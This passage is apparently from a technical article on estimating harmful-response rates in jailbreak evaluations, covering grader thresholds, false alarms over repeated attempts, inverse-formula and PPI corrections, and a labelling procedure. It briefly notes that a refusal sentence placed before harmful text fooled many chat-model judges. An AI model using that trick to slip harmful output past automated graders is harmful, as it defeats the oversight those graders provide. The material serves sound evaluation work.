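With a scalar scorer, the evaluator chooses the error rates by choosing a threshold. Because a score trained on comparisons has no fixed zero, the threshold has to come from labelled responses. Suppose higher scores mean more harm, safe responses average 0 and harmful ones average 2, and both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If 10% of responses are harmful, three possible thresholds give these results:

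| Threshold | False positive rate | False negative rate | *J* | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.68 | 22.7% |
| 1.7 | 4.5% | 38.2% | 0.57 | 10.2% |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 69.1% | 0.30 | 3.6% |

A low threshold suits an evaluator who wants people to read everything suspicious, since reviewers can discard false positives but will never see the responses the grader missed. For an uncorrected count, a threshold of 1.7 is accurate only near this example's rate of harm, where false positives and misses nearly cancel. At the same threshold, a true rate of 1% would be measured as 5.0%, and a true rate of 30% as 21.7%. For a corrected count, the best threshold gives the narrowest confidence interval. When harm is rare, it can be stricter than the one with the highest *J*. In this example, 1.7 gives a narrower interval than 1.0.

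A threshold chosen on one model's responses may not suit another's. Suppose a second model writes in a style that raises all its scores by 0.5. At a threshold of 1.7, the false positive rate rises from 4.5% to 11.5%, and a true harm rate of 10% is measured as 18.2%. The scorer separates harmful from safe responses equally well for both models, with an AUROC of 0.92, so a good AUROC on each model does not reveal the problem. The audits described earlier found shifts of this kind when only the style of a response changed.

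The evaluator also needs to measure the error rates on labelled responses that weren't used to choose the threshold. Otherwise the threshold will partly fit the quirks of the responses it is tested on, and the error rates will look lower than they are.

### False alarms over repeated attempts

The earlier figure of a 63% chance of a false alarm, for a 1% false positive rate and 100 harmless responses, comes from a general formula. If the false positive rate is *f* and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *K* harmless responses is

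1 − (1 − *f*)^*K*

Real successes accumulate in the same way. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* calculates that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts and about a 98% chance in 400. Chouldechova and colleagues would call it incoherent to compare the success rate for one attempt with the rate for 400. Their analogy is a medical trial that reports two-year survival for one treatment and three-year survival for the other.

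Errors are rarely independent in practice. If a grader always flags harmless responses to 1% of requests and never flags any others, the chance of a false alarm stays at 1% however many attempts the attack makes. With an average false positive rate of 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 attempts can be anywhere from 1% to 63%. Only labels from repeated responses to the same requests can narrow that range.

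Lowering the false positive rate enough is difficult. Keeping the chance of any false alarm below 5% over 100 independent attempts requires a rate of about 0.05% per attempt. To show with 95% confidence that a grader is that accurate, people would have to confirm that about 6,000 responses are safe and find that the grader flagged none of them.

Requiring more than one flag is easier. With a 1% false positive rate and independent errors, the chance of at least two false alarms in 100 attempts is 26%, and the chance of at least three is 8%. But this rule also discards an attack that really succeeds once in 100 attempts.

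### Three corrections and their assumptions

The inverse formula needs only the grader's two error rates, which the evaluator estimates from a labelled sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it in a study of peer reviews, where GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The study used these results to correct the model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. It also repeated the calculation 10,000 times, resampling the papers and the error rates, so that the confidence intervals reflect uncertainty in both.

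The correction is fragile when the observed rate is low. With that study's error rates, an observed rate of 5% would be corrected to 2.2%. If the model had wrongly matched five of the 94 pairs instead of three, the corrected rate would have been negative.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects the observed rate by multiplying it by precision. This leaves out the harmful responses that the grader missed, so the evaluator also has to divide by recall (1 − FNR) to recover *p*. Gao, who compared the HarmBench classifier with prompted chat models, recommends that papers report precision and recall on human-labelled responses alongside a precision-corrected success rate.

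Prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimates the average bias directly, without separating it into two kinds of error. People label a random sample of the responses, and the evaluator subtracts the average difference between grade and label:

PPI estimate = grader's rate on unlabelled responses − (grader's rate on labelled responses − human rate on labelled responses)

Suppose a grader flags 30% of the unlabelled responses. On the labelled ones, it flags 31% and people judge 12% harmful. The estimated rate of harm is 30% − (31% − 12%) = 11%.

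Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced PPI in 2023. A year later they added a version called PPI++, which starts from the human rate and adjusts it by a weight λ:

PPI++ estimate = human rate + λ(grader's rate on unlabelled responses − grader's rate on labelled responses)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 leaves the grader out. PPI++ chooses the λ that minimizes variance. When there are far more unlabelled responses than labelled ones, the best λ is close to the share of flagged responses that are harmful minus the share of unflagged responses that are harmful. A poor grader therefore gets little weight. In the example, a λ of 0.3 would give 12 + 0.3 × (30 − 31) = 11.7%.

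Each of the three corrections assumes that something different stays the same between the labelled responses and the ones being corrected. Suppose the evaluator labels responses from a system with a true harm rate of 20% and uses those labels to correct the measured rate for a system with a true harm rate of 5%. Suppose also that the grader has the published MLCommons error rates on both systems.

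| Correction | Carried over from the first system | Estimate for the second (true rate 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse formula | Error rates of 37.9% and 16.4% | 5.0% |
| Multiplying by precision | Precision of 35.5% | 14.3% |
| PPI | Average bias of 27.0 points | 13.1% |

Precision and average bias depend on how common harm is, so values measured on one system may not hold for a system with a different rate. Lee and colleagues prefer the inverse formula for this reason. In their simulations, its estimates stayed unbiased when the labelled sample and the test data had different true rates, but PPI's estimates did not.

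Their argument assumes that the grader's error rates are the same in both samples, but this assumption tends to fail when the tested model or the attack changes. Fiedler (2026) documents a severe failure in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. He used language-model judges to mark two models' answers to multiple-choice questions and compared the corrected results with the true scores. In biology, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

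| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Inverse formula, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Inverse formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Sharing the error rates made the result much worse than no correction, and the narrow interval hid the problem. The inverse formula divides by *J*, so a small mismatch in the error rates causes a large error in the result. With a *J* of 0.457 and a true rate of 5%, underestimating the false positive rate by one point raises the corrected rate by about two points. PPI++ gave the right sign but overstated the lead, and its interval did not contain the true value.

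Testing whether *J* differs between models helps but isn't sufficient. In mathematics, where the two models were nearly tied, the difference in *J* could have been due to chance. The inverse formula with shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ put it 0.9 points behind, with an interval that included zero. These tasks measure correctness rather than harm, but the formula is the same.

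PPI and PPI++ work even when the grader's error rates differ between models, as long as people label a random sample of each model's responses. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications of these methods to AI evaluation assume a sampling scheme that doesn't depend on earlier results. An evaluator who labels more responses wherever the first few look alarming breaks this assumption and needs one of the newer methods designed for adaptive sampling.

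### How many labels a correction saves

If people have to label a random sample anyway, the evaluator could just report the share they find harmful. A correction is worthwhile only if it gives a narrower interval from the same number of labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for the variance of each method. The next table shows how many labels each correction needs, according to these formulas, to be as precise as 100 human labels used alone. The calculation assumes large samples and an unlimited supply of automatic grades.

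| Grader's error rates (FPR, FNR) | True rate | Labels needed, inverse formula | Labels needed, PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 5% | 20% | 37 | 27 |
| 5%, 5% | 5% | 123 | 55 |
| 10%, 10% | 20% | 88 | 47 |
| 10%, 10% | 5% | 296 | 75 |
| 37.9%, 16.4% | 20% | 646 | 87 |
| 37.9%, 16.4% | 5% | 2,323 | 96 |

PPI++ saves labels in every row, but the saving almost disappears with a poor grader. The inverse formula helps only when the grader is accurate and harm is fairly common. Lee and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the two error rates are equal, the inverse formula can beat human labels alone only when both are below about 15%. At 10%, it does so only for true rates between 17% and 83%. The formula's main advantage is that an evaluator can reuse old labels on a new system, but that reuse depends on the assumption that Fiedler's results undermine.

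Tests on real data agree with the calculation. Chen and colleagues used human votes comparing pairs of chatbots, treated 10% of them as labelled, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the rest. Across 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals for one chatbot's win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with ordinary PPI, and 76 to 96 with the inverse formula. In some cases, none of the uncorrected intervals contained the true value.

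PPI++ was therefore about three times as precise as the inverse formula. But each split had only 41 to 49 human labels, which alone would give an interval 24 to 26 points wide by the standard formula. With judges this weak (*J* between 0.14 and 0.46), the automatic grades seem to have added nothing. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that on other chatbot votes, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the inverse formula to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

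A small labelled sample can still correct rankings. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) applied PPI with 5% of the answers labelled. The resulting model rankings correlated at 0.77 with the true ranking on GPQA, a set of science questions, and at 0.79 on Omni-MATH. The intervals contained the true value about 89% of the time on both.

Scalar scorers have an advantage here because PPI and PPI++ don't need a threshold. The evaluator can use the labelled sample to estimate the probability of harm at each score, average those probabilities over all the responses, and add the average remaining error on the labelled ones. A score far above the threshold then counts for more than one just above it. Chen and colleagues simulated judges that gave ratings from 1 to 3. When the true relationship between rating and outcome was curved, estimating the average outcome at each rating gave narrower intervals than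 assuming a straight line. They didn't test this on harmful responses or reward models.

### A validation procedure

The following procedure combines these results with the recommendations in the sources.

1. Define the rate before grading anything. The definition should cover what counts as harmful, which requests the result should represent, which attacks are allowed and how many attempts each request gets. It should also state whether a response that complies but gives useless instructions counts.

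2. Draw a random sample for labelling from every tested model under every condition, including plain requests. Labels from older models can't replace these. Maple and colleagues' labelled set had no examples of two attacks that they added to the benchmark later. They also found that labels varied more with the model that wrote the response than with the person who labelled it, and recommend drawing labels from more models.

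3. Include responses that the grader judged safe. The evaluator can label a larger share of the flagged responses, but then has to weight the labels. Suppose a grader flags 1,000 of 10,000 responses, and people label 200 flagged and 200 unflagged ones. Each flagged label represents 5 responses and each unflagged one represents 45. If people find 100 harmful responses among the flagged and 4 among the unflagged, the estimate is 500 + 180 = 680, or 6.8%. Labelling only flagged responses would have given 5%. The 180 rests on just four labels, so an evaluator who wants a precise total will need to label many more unflagged responses.

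4. Have at least two people label each response without seeing the grade or the name of the model, and report how often they agree. In the MLCommons project, nine people labelled the first 40 responses, and their agreement score on the final verdict was 0.88. One person labelled each of the others.

5. Split the labelled data by request. Use one part to choose the threshold and the other to measure the error rates, so that near-identical responses to the same request don't end up in both.

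6. Calculate the false positive rate, false negative rate and *J* for each model and attack, with confidence intervals. Check that the observed rate isn't below the false positive rate. Gao also recommends an adversarial check, because a refusal sentence placed before harmful text changed 39% to 88% of his chat-model judges' verdicts.

7. Estimate each model's rate with PPI++ and its own labels. Calculate the interval by resampling whole requests, because responses to the same request tend to be right or wrong together. When comparing models, resample the same requests for all of them. If the interval is no narrower than the one from human labels alone, report the human rate.

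The report should give the raw and corrected rates, the method of correction, the number of labels from each model and attack, the error rates, the threshold, the number of attempts per request and the exact version of the grader. Fiedler adds that it should list the sources of uncertainty the intervals include and state whether any models shared labels. When *J* is low or differs clearly between models, he advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.
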